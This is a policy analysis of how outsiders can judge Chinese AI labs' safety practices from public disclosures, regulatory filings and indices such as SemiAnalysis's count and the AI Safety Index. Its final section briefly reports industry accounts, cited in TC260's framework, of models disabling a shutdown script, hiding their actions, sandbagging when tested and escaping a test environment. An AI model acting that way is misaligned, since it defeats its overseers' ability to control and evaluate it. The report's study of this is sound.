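# Judging Chinese AI labs' safety practices from what they disclose, and how relations with the state shape it

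## The labs, the regulators and the Chinese word for safety

Chinese companies build some of the most widely used AI models in the world, but they publish little about how they test those models for danger. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for 31 of 857 releases by nine leading developers. A lab that publishes no results may not test at all, or it may test and either keep the results to itself or show them only to the government.

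Outsiders who have to judge a Chinese AI lab, such as a company choosing a model or an official deciding whether to allow one, cannot inspect the lab themselves. They rely on its safety disclosure, meaning anything it makes public about the risks of its models and how it tests or limits them, and on the results of other people's tests. Knowing who the firms are, which parts of the Chinese state they deal with, and what they mean by the word usually translated as "safety" helps in using both sources.

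### Nine developers

SemiAnalysis counted releases from four large internet companies and five start-ups. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), includes all nine among the Chinese developers working on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

- Alibaba, a listed e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and releases many of them under a licence that permits almost any use.
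- ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and has some open models.
- Tencent, which lists its shares in Hong Kong, develops its own models, some of them open, and has put money into all five of the start-ups below.
- Baidu, the listed search company, was a loud defender of closed models until June 2025, when it released the weights of Ernie 4.5.
- DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and took its first outside money in 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still holds about 67 percent of it, by the estimate in IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). It releases open weights and is reportedly preparing to list in Shanghai.
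- Moonshot, maker of the open-weight Kimi models, has filed confidentially to raise $3 billion in Hong Kong. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) names Alibaba, Tencent and the state-owned carrier China Mobile among its backers.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, spun out of Tsinghua University with money from Alibaba, Tencent and state entities. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and releases its GLM models openly.
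- MiniMax, another open-weight developer with Alibaba and Tencent among its backers, joined the Hong Kong exchange in the same month. Like Z.ai, it wants a second listing on the mainland, according to 节点财经's *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026).
- StepFun, which a former Microsoft vice-president founded in Shanghai in 2023, counts Tencent and a Shanghai state investment company among its investors, as 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026) reports. It released Step 3.7 Flash openly in May 2026. Its plan to list in Hong Kong has reportedly stopped since the fall of Shanghai's party secretary, an event that Lianhe Zaobao's *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (2026) connects with the suspension.

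The nine cases are connected. Tencent has invested in all the start-ups, Alibaba has backed at least three of them, and several firms are listing, or trying to list, under the same regulators at the same time. If they all behave alike, shared owners and circumstances may explain it just as well as a shared attitude to safety.

Chinese labs also take state money, and at DeepSeek the amount has grown quickly. State investors supplied about 2 percent of the first round, which raised some 51 billion yuan in June 2026, and about 27 percent of the second, which raised 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion). The percentages come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as cited in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports that the investors' money went into partnerships that Liang controls and carries no votes, though ownership on that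 scale would normally bring influence. (The national AI fund was outside that arrangement in the first round, with a stake of about 980 million yuan.) So the state investors probably cannot use their shares to order DeepSeek to publish or withhold a test result. China Mobile and China Telecom, both in the second round, have other ways to influence DeepSeek because they also sell cloud services to the business customers it wants.

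Sources disagree about how far Beijing directs the whole sector. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, calls open-weight release a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence, backed by state policy and capital. Meinhardt and colleagues see the state's role as substantial but not the only factor. They say it has mostly created good conditions for open models, through talent, computing infrastructure and encouragement, and has seldom subsidised the developers directly. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and the premier invited Liang to a government symposium only after its V3 model had drawn wide attention.

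The Stanford brief dates from December 2025, before the state investors arrived, so its point about DeepSeek's independence now fits the company's origins better than its present. But state investment after DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that the state planned that success. The dispute matters for safety because a lab that publishes little may be doing what officials prefer if the state directs it closely, but has made its own choice if it mostly runs itself.

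### What the state bodies want

No single office supervises these companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing on the coming US-China talks, describes the Chinese agencies and their powers. The rough outline below combines that description with what is known about the technical institutes.

| Body | What it has to work with | What it wants from a lab |
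|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Clearance of generative AI services, algorithm and data rules | Output within legal and political limits, and a security assessment |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy, technical standards | A growing industry that builds to common standards |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls, trade tools | Control over technology and deals that cross the border |
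| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Planning, investment, computing infrastructure | Investment that fits state plans, and a say when AI firms restructure overseas |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Standards and guidance | Conformity with both |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Testing and standards expertise | Models to evaluate |
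| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | A network of experts with government connections | Support for a common Chinese voice abroad |

The CAC has the most direct power over a lab, because a generative AI service must register with it and undergo a security assessment before it can lawfully launch in China. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, and the agency's idea of a safe model reflects that. The NDRC and the commerce ministry get involved when a company raises money, moves its legal home or sells technology abroad. The commerce ministry has limited autonomy, and the NDRC can step in over it in sensitive cases.

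No body in the table is responsible for frontier risk, the risk that the most capable models cause severe, large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. Asia Society finds that Beijing has no body that both specialises in evaluating such risks and holds authority over them. CnAISDA's founders presented it in February 2025 as China's version of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and does not itself test models. Some of its members, including CAICT, do test models. Their evaluations range from checking for output that harms the national image to checking whether a model would help somebody make dangerous chemicals, and their quality is sometimes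 unclear.

The United States has a milder version of the same gap. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cannot block a release either, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. CnAISDA appears to be on good terms with the leading Chinese labs, but Asia Society sees no sign of testers working as closely with them. A Chinese lab with worrying results from a bioweapons test would therefore have to work out which office, if any, would accept them.

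### Two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". A developer who writes that a model has passed an *anquan* evaluation may mean that it avoids forbidden political topics, refuses to help make a nerve agent, or is secure against attackers. Most misunderstandings of Chinese labs come from confusing the first two meanings. Content safety, which means keeping a model's output within legal and political limits, is the main concern of China's binding rules on generative AI. A lab can do a great deal of work on content safety without doing any on frontier risks, such as a model helping someone make a nerve agent.

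A set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025, effective from that November, gives a good idea of what content safety involves. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, developers must filter training data, standardise data labelling and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. The standards name 31 main risks. Some would be familiar in any country, but the first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", including harm to national unity and social stability. A set of sample questions, co-written by a body involved in drafting the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as an attack on national unity.

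In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, signed a safety pledge. The Chinese title uses *anquan*; the English version has "AI safety and security". Both versions mention red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. This could mean specialists testing for frontier risks, such as whether a model will help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, or it could mean testing with the bank of 2,000 questions from the CAC's standards. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reads the pledge broadly in the first way, and sees in it a surprising consensus between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe.

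The China Media Project uses this pledge to warn against what it calls imagined convergence, the belief that China and the West now worry about the same dangers. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the CAC's standards, which were in preparation from at least February 2024, so the companies knew the official meaning of *anquan* when they signed. The essay also cautions that the party's ambitions for AI limit what any company or scientist can do independently, and that part of what the Chinese state regards as safe is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The China Media Project also asked three models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models replied with statements about the government's good work and named no programmes. Alibaba's recommended some but also praised official initiatives.

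That is decent evidence that content controls extend to the models themselves, including versions that people use through foreign providers. But neither it nor the overlap between signatories and drafters shows whether the same labs test for biological or cyber risks. A company that helps to write censorship standards can also employ people who worry about rogue AI. Two scientists who contributed to the standards had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and his Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan.

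People who see convergence can cite more than a pledge. Sheehan argues that official uses of "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents, though vague, have begun to include international concerns about existential risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further, writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Singer and colleagues describe a group of well-connected Chinese experts who seem sincerely worried about catastrophe, and who drew on years of contact with foreign scientists to create an institution with government backing. The best evidence is probably the AI Safety Governance Framework that TC260 issued with China's national computer emergency response centre. Its second version, issued in September 2025, covers loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and it grades risks. The China Media Project's essay does not discuss the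 framework.

Even so, Singer and colleagues are more guarded than Clark. They suspect that the government supports CnAISDA largely because it wants a seat in global discussions, and as of June 2025 they saw little effect on domestic policy, especially on the testing of Chinese frontier models. They and Clark may be looking at different things. Chinese experts and official guidance have taken up frontier risk, but the rules that decide whether a chatbot may launch are still mostly about content. What a lab must do is therefore quite far from what its more worried scientists would like it to do, and a general statement about *anquan* could refer to either. Readers can tell which one a lab means by whether it names hazards such as violations of "core socialist values" or "loss of control".

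### From a promise to an audit

Labs also differ in the kinds of disclosure they make. The weakest is a pledge, which covers future conduct, usually in general terms, and contains no information about any particular model. A frontier safety framework is more useful because the company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, so outsiders can later tell if it breaks its own rules. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published one in July 2025, and DeepSeek published its first frontier-risk policy on 3 December 2026. However, a framework is still a plan, and even an excellent one doesn't show that the company has run the tests.

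A lab's statement that it tested a model at least refers to something that has happened. It might be a single sentence in a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits. But nobody outside the lab can check it, and "we carried out thorough safety evaluations" could describe six weeks of expert work or an afternoon of testing with a question bank.

A test result is much stronger evidence, because other people can dispute it and, where the weights are open, try to reproduce it. Reporting was uneven in 2025 across the four Chinese model families that Meinhardt and colleagues compared. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 had a section on safety evaluations, though it came out two and a half weeks after the model. DeepSeek published its first report on R1 two days after launch, but a 12-page safety report came only with the later, peer-reviewed version. For Alibaba's Qwen3 and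 Z.ai's GLM-4.5, their brief notes detailed capability scores but mentions no safety section. A result that a developer publishes months after release may be sound, but it could not have helped anyone decide whether to install the model in the first week.

The strongest disclosure is an outside audit, in which the developer gives independent testers access and lets them report what they find, so the lab can't choose which results the public sees. Self-reported numbers need this check. Meinhardt and colleagues note that CAISI found many leading models performed differently under independent testing than their developers had reported. Those were capability scores, which labs have every reason to measure carefully. Outsiders who download open weights and test them without asking may learn just as much about the model, but the developer has disclosed nothing, and they learn no more about its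 own practices.

The strength of a disclosure is separate from the risk it covers. A lab could publish exact, reproducible figures on how often its models refuse political questions, yet publish nothing about pathogens. It may have run pathogen tests and disliked the results, run them and seen no reason to publish, or never thought of running them. The public record would look the same in each case, so anyone judging the lab still has to infer what it does from what it discloses.

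## Counting what a lab has published

An outsider should check how much a lab has published before trying to explain why it hasn't published more. The widest count so far is SemiAnalysis's *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, published in October 2026. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 and found safety results for 3.6 percent of them. How bad that figure is depends on what SemiAnalysis counted as a result and as a release.

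### What SemiAnalysis accepted as a result

The Russian news site SecurityLab reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026) that SemiAnalysis credited a release only if it could find a model-specific safety result, meaning a published finding about how that version of the model did in a safety test. The result could concern harmful answers, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A company's general assurance that it tests its models did not qualify.

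| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model-specific safety result | 31 | 3.6% |
| Claim of testing, without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| Mention only in press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

If SemiAnalysis had also accepted the bare claims and the press mentions, the total would have risen only to 44 releases, or 5.1 percent.

The rule is strict about which model a result describes but loose about the subject, so some of the 31 results may concern only content safety. Nine releases had results at or before launch. According to SecurityLab, four of the nine documents described how safely the model behaves and three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats, so at least two did neither. About three of 857 launches, then, had results relevant to frontier risk by launch. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment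 of dangerous capabilities.

SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, used the count to argue that Chinese safety rules affect services already running more than they affect how fast labs develop and release new models. A very low percentage helps that argument. But the count rests on public documents, so anyone with enough patience can redo it, and the choice most worth revisiting is the unit of counting.

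### What counts as a release

Alibaba accounts for 238 of the 857 releases, more than a quarter, because its total includes every size and snapshot of its models. Developers often train a model in several sizes and write one technical report for the whole family, mostly about the largest model. A lab that published excellent results for the largest of eight models would score one out of eight under this rule.

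Model families are a fairer unit than individual models for judging how a lab behaves. The largest model in a family is usually the most dangerous, and a lab that tests it carefully has done the most important testing. Counting each model separately is still useful to a company that plans to install a small one. The small model may refuse fewer dangerous requests than the larger one, so the company needs the small model's own results.

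The published figures do not sort releases into families, but they give limits for the share of families with at least one result. If families have *k* members on average, the lower limit is the share of releases with a result, and the upper limit is *k* times that. If *k* is five, for example, the 857 releases make about 171 families. If the 31 results all belong to different families, 18 percent of families have one. If the results fall in as few families as possible, seven families, or 4 percent, have at least one.

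| Unit | With a result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All releases | 31 of 857 | 3.6% |
| Releases by the four large companies | 11 of 540 | 2.0% |
| Releases by the five start-ups | 20 of 317 | 6.3% |
| All releases except Alibaba's | 20 to 31 of 619 | 3.2% to 5.0% |
| Reasoning models | not given | about 7% |
| Families, if each had five members | 7 to 31 of 171 | 4% to 18% |

So two analysts could read the same documents and honestly report 4 percent or 18 percent, depending on the unit they count. The rate for results at launch stays low either way. It cannot exceed about 5 percent if each family has five members, or about 10 percent if each has ten. It is therefore true however one counts that very few Chinese models come with safety results on the day of release, but the figure of 3.6 percent for Chinese models with safety results holds for only one unit.

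The unit also affects comparisons between firms. The start-ups' rate is three times that of the large companies. If Alibaba's 238 releases were grouped into 40 families (an invented number) and the large companies' 11 results all stayed separate, the large companies' rate would rise to 3.2 percent and the start-ups' lead would shrink to a factor of two. A fair comparison would have to group the start-ups' models as well. A single thorough report covering several model sizes could also supply several of the start-ups' 20 results, so their apparent lead in openness may come from a handful of documents.

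A count of frontier releases, meaning each lab's most capable model at the time, would be better still. The closest figure SemiAnalysis has is for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. SecurityLab reports that 93 percent of these had no published results. The 7 percent that did is about double the overall rate, though the category presumably still mixes flagships with small models. It does leave out the oldest releases, which helps because hardly any developer published tests for dangerous capabilities in 2021, so missing results for a model from that year are poor evidence of what the same lab does now.

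### One flagship per company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, avoids the problem of sizes and snapshots by looking mainly at one flagship model per company. It covers three of the nine Chinese developers, along with five American companies and one European one. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not.

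The staff also listed what each company had published about its flagship in five risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (a model deceiving people to pursue its own aims) and manipulation. The last column below counts the areas in which the company reported a risk test.

| Company and flagship | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Areas with a published test |
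|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | C+ | C+ | 5 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | C | C+ | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C | C | C+ | 5 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D | D+ | D+ | 4 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | D | D- | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | D- | D- | F | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D | F | D- | 4 |
| DeepSeek, V4 | D | F | F | 0 |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | not graded | F | F | 0 |

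This comes closest to comparing Chinese and Western developers under one rule. The five American companies had published something in 22 of their 25 areas, while the three Chinese companies had published nothing in their 15 and Mistral had published nothing in its five.

A tally like this doesn't show large differences in quality. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get dangerous help from the model, and reported several other tests. xAI gave benchmark scores and assigned the model no risk level, but each company's disclosure counts as one entry. Even the best American disclosures were mostly self-reported. The institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

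Z.ai's count of zero also leaves out some of what it disclosed. The institute recorded that Z.ai had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through the final round of safety evaluations, but it found no details of those evaluations. In SemiAnalysis's terms, that is a claim without figures. Z.ai did publish a score of 43.2 percent for GLM-5 on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find security holes in real software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment because Z.ai presented it as a measure of what the model can do, but it did count the same benchmark when Anthropic used it in its own assessment of cyber risk.

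Both decisions are defensible. Whatever Z.ai's reason for publishing the CyberGym score, outsiders can use it to help judge how useful GLM-5 might be to an attacker. But it is no evidence that anyone at Z.ai considered whether the score was too high for an open release, so readers assessing the lab's practices rather than the model should probably discount it. Counting it would bring the Chinese total to one area in 15.

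### What the grades add

The overall grades don't match the pattern in the last column. The Future of Life Institute failed DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, one company each from China, the United States and Europe, and called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". That is a fair verdict on safety as a whole, but the overall grades also reflect things other than disclosure. xAI published tests in four areas and still failed, partly because its Grok chatbot had reportedly produced large numbers of sexual images of children. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finished above it without publishing any such tests. The index's risk assessment grades are therefore a better measure of disclosure, and on these all three Chinese companies and Mistral got an F.

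In December 2025, Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades, with Alibaba Cloud just behind DeepSeek, according to Newswav's *'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study*. By July, Western companies held two of the three lowest places, although Alibaba Cloud's grade had stayed the same and those of the other two Chinese companies had fallen. Only Alibaba Cloud moved up the ranking, and it did so because DeepSeek and xAI fell below it.

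DeepSeek's drop from a D to an F does not prove that its practices got worse. The Future of Life Institute had added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use, and a new expert had joined the panel. The models under review had also changed, since the evidence in the December edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) stopped at 8 November 2025. DeepSeek published its policy in December 2026, after both editions, so it had no published safety framework when it received an F in that area.

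Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its worries. These views probably make the grades harsher for every company, but it is less clear that they make the grades unfair to Chinese companies in particular. The panel includes Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and the graders were briefed on Chinese law so that they would not judge Chinese companies purely by American habits.

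The index also cannot independently confirm SemiAnalysis's finding. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and so finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. If a lab tests thoroughly but publishes nothing, both projects will mark it down for the same missing documents. Treating the F and the 3.6 percent as separate pieces of evidence would therefore count the same lack of disclosure twice.

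### The missing Western count

Nobody appears to have applied SemiAnalysis's rule to Western developers, so there is no Western rate to compare with the 3.6 percent. The long system cards that come with new Claude and GPT models are a poor substitute because they describe flagships. Western companies also release small models and updated snapshots, and a count that included them all would give a lower rate than the flagships suggest, though how much lower is unknown.

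The choice of product also matters, because a company can document a model at length and still publish very little about a product built from it. The AI Agent Index, a project on AI systems that carry out tasks for their users, looked at 30 leading agents built mainly in the United States and China. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of these agents have their own published system card.

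The law explains part of the difference between countries. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, though some of these laws had not yet taken effect when the Future of Life Institute compiled its index. The institute found no binding national rule in China that deals explicitly with frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. When an American lab publishes a summary and a Chinese lab does not, the reason may only be that the American lab is legally required to.

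But law cannot be the whole explanation. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) already credited three of seven companies, all Western (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), with substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. They were doing this before most of the state laws could have required it. Mistral is based in the region with the most developed AI regulation, yet it had published nothing by June 2026. Its blank row is a good reason not to treat silence as peculiar to Chinese labs.

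### Documents that a search can miss

An analyst who finds no safety results from a lab may have missed them. Chinese safety results appear in technical reports and model cards, but also in places where an English-speaking analyst may not look. *Abandoned?*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, follows up on safety benchmarks from Chinese organisations. One of these organisations, the benchmarking group SuperCLUE, published its first safety results in September 2023.

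Some published results can't be counted by model because they don't name the model. In July 2025 CAICT, the state-affiliated testing academy, released evaluations of 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, so the other two were presumably rated higher. Most of the reported results are anonymous, so an outsider can learn that a Chinese tester had concerns about several widely used Chinese models, but can't match most of the findings to a model. And because CAICT did the testing, even a named result would show little about the developers' own safety practices.

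Missed documents could plausibly add some releases to the 31, but even 50 more would still leave more than 90 percent of releases without a result.

Late publication causes a different kind of error. SecurityLab reports that 16 models in SemiAnalysis's count received results only after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. (With the nine that were on time, that makes 25, and the other six may be results that SemiAnalysis could not date.) A model released on 1 September 2026 had only two weeks to get a result before the count closed. The most recent releases will therefore look worse than they eventually turn out to be, so a fair count would leave out the last few months or revisit them later.

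A late result is nearly as good as a prompt one as evidence of a lab's habits, because it shows that the lab can run the test and is willing to publish the outcome. But if the weights are open, the lab cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded, however alarming the result.

### Keeping a record for one lab

Someone judging a single lab can avoid most of these problems, because the lab will have only a few frontier releases to check. It is best to list those releases before searching, so that finding a good report does not influence which ones are included. The search should cover the model card, the technical report and its later versions, the company's Chinese and English sites, any journal article, and, for a publicly traded company, its filings to investors.

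Each release then needs its launch date, the date of the earliest safety result, the dangers that result covers, and who did the testing. Claims without figures should have their own column rather than be recorded as blanks, because a claim may later prove false. The entry for GLM-5 in June 2026 would record a mention of safety evaluations without details, a CyberGym score of 43.2 percent offered as a measure of ability, and nothing on automated research, scheming or manipulation.

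A blank entry should include the date of the search. Results for at least one model in SemiAnalysis's count appeared almost a year after its release, so anyone who checked at six months would have correctly recorded none.

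## Finding out what a lab reports to the government in private

A lab that publishes no safety results may still have reported many to the CAC, China's internet regulator. Labs must give the CAC a security assessment before launching a public AI service, so a lab that has launched one has almost certainly tested it for content safety. Outsiders cannot read these private reports, but they can read the rules on what the reports must contain.

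### Before a launch

The binding law is the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17 covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which is broad enough to include any popular chatbot. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and submit it to the regulator as part of a registration called a filing. The measures don't apply to a company that only develops a model, or uses it in-house, without offering it to the public in mainland China.

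The measures don't specify the content of the assessment, which TC260 later set out in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as the yardstick for the Article 17 assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a fuller version as a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654. It is one of the content standards that took effect in November 2025.

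A developer that follows these texts goes through roughly these steps:

1. It samples each source of training data before and after collection, and drops any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters the rest.
2. It builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and three banks of test questions. One has at least 2,000 questions that might provoke bad answers, one has 500 that the model should refuse, and one has 500 that it should answer.
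3. It tests samples of the data and of the model's answers.
4. It writes a report that marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and attaches evidence.
5. If it did the work in-house, the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the assessment and for its legal side sign the report.
6. It submits the report with its filing.

The pass marks are the same in both texts.

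| What the lab checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
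| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

(TC260-003 has two software checks of the answers, one with keywords and one with a trained classifier, and each needs its own 1,000 questions.)

An acceptable answer contains none of the 31 risks in the standards. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", from inciting subversion to promoting obscenity, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive uses such as medicine. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that refuses every question about China will fail.

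Even under the newer standard, a lab scores at least 2,600 answers before launch, though some questions may appear in more than one sample. But the lab writes the questions and may mark the answers itself, since hiring a third party is optional. GB/T 45654 also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If those questions overlap with the ones in the final assessment, the score will partly measure how well the model has learned those questions.

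The specified size of the question banks is also less binding than it looks. TC260-003 only recommends it, and missing a recommendation does not affect the report's overall conclusion. The 2025 standard has firmer wording but puts the number in an appendix "for reference". The 90 percent pass mark is in the main text, but it allows 100 bad answers in every 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude remarks about someone's occupation but would be alarming for working instructions for making a nerve agent.

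### After a launch

Once the service is running, the provider has to keep monitoring what users type and what the model answers. Under the 2023 measures, if it finds illegal output it must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also report users who use the service to break the law. Inspectors can ask the company to explain its training data and algorithm, and it has to cooperate.

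Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes a wider push on AI safety and incident reporting, including amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong, so they don't predict what a more capable model might do.

Under both TC260 texts, providers are supposed to repeat the safety assessment in-house after an important update, but they have no duty to send the new report to the regulator. The CAC may ask for it anyway, but the 857 releases in SemiAnalysis's count did not necessarily each have their own government file. A chatbot that the CAC cleared two years ago may now run on a much stronger model, and the company may not have sent the CAC its latest assessment.

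It is also unclear whether GB/T 45654 covers open-weight releases. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive interface, a programmable interface "etc." Uploading a file of weights is not listed, though the "etc." could be read to include it. Most of the nine labs also run chatbots or sell access to their models, so the rules for those services apply to them.

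### What the public register shows

The CAC publishes lists of filed algorithms and AI services. ChinAI reported in mid-2025 that Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium had analysed 3,739 generative AI tools in the algorithm registry. Schaefer pointed out that nobody has a comparable list of the public-facing generative algorithms operating in the United States.

A register entry mostly identifies the product, its company and the filing. It does not include the assessment report, the test questions or the scores. Article 19 of the 2023 measures also requires officials and assessors to keep the trade secrets they learn confidential. So an outsider can confirm that a lab filed and can work out from the standards roughly what it tested, but cannot see whether it scored 91 or 99 percent.

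The register also omits products that the CAC turned away, so anyone who uses it to compare labs sees only labs whose products passed.

### Binding duties and official advice

Chinese agencies publish a great many documents about AI safety, and English-language summaries often call all of them "rules". Only some are binding.

Under trial ethics-review measures that took effect in December 2023, a company whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee of at least seven people and register it on a national platform. Outside experts must do a second review of some projects, including those on models that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems where people's safety is at stake. An ethics committee at a Chinese lab may therefore show only that the lab obeys the law. The committee's minutes would be more informative, but they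 aren't public.

The rules on AI companions are binding too. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, judged the final version softer overall than the December 2025 draft but stricter on protecting children.

Chinese authorities have mostly responded to AI agents with advice. AI Safety in China reports that the open-source agent OpenClaw spread so fast in China in early 2026 that the industry ministry's vulnerability database, the national computer emergency response centre and the Ministry of State Security all issued warnings. The ministry's guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", became a minor hit on social media. TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, running and removing OpenClaw. The law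 firm MoFo describes TC260's practice guides as practical help rather than binding regulation.

The most ambitious of these texts is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which goes much further into frontier risk than the filing standards do. TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their actions or performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. TC260 warns that such behaviour calls the validity of safety evaluations into question, and it calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risk.

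TC260 considers it a weakness of closed models that outsiders have trouble auditing their safety mechanisms, so at least one official Chinese body has put in writing that outside checks matter. It also notes that people can remove the safeguards from open models and that the developer cannot then fix every copy.

Even so, a lab can ignore the framework without breaking the law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is a voluntary benchmark, which regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* called the first version, from 2024, a "toolbox" rather than hard law, and that description still applies.

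| Text | Legal force | What it does about frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Sets no specific test |
| Ethics-review measures (2023) | Binding in sensitive areas | Leaves it to the committee |
| AI companion rules (2026) | Binding | Deals with other harms |
| TC260-003 (2024) | Supports the Interim Measures | Calls for attention, sets no test |
| GB/T 45654 (2025) | Recommended standard | Sets no test |
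| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Voluntary | Describes the risks at length |

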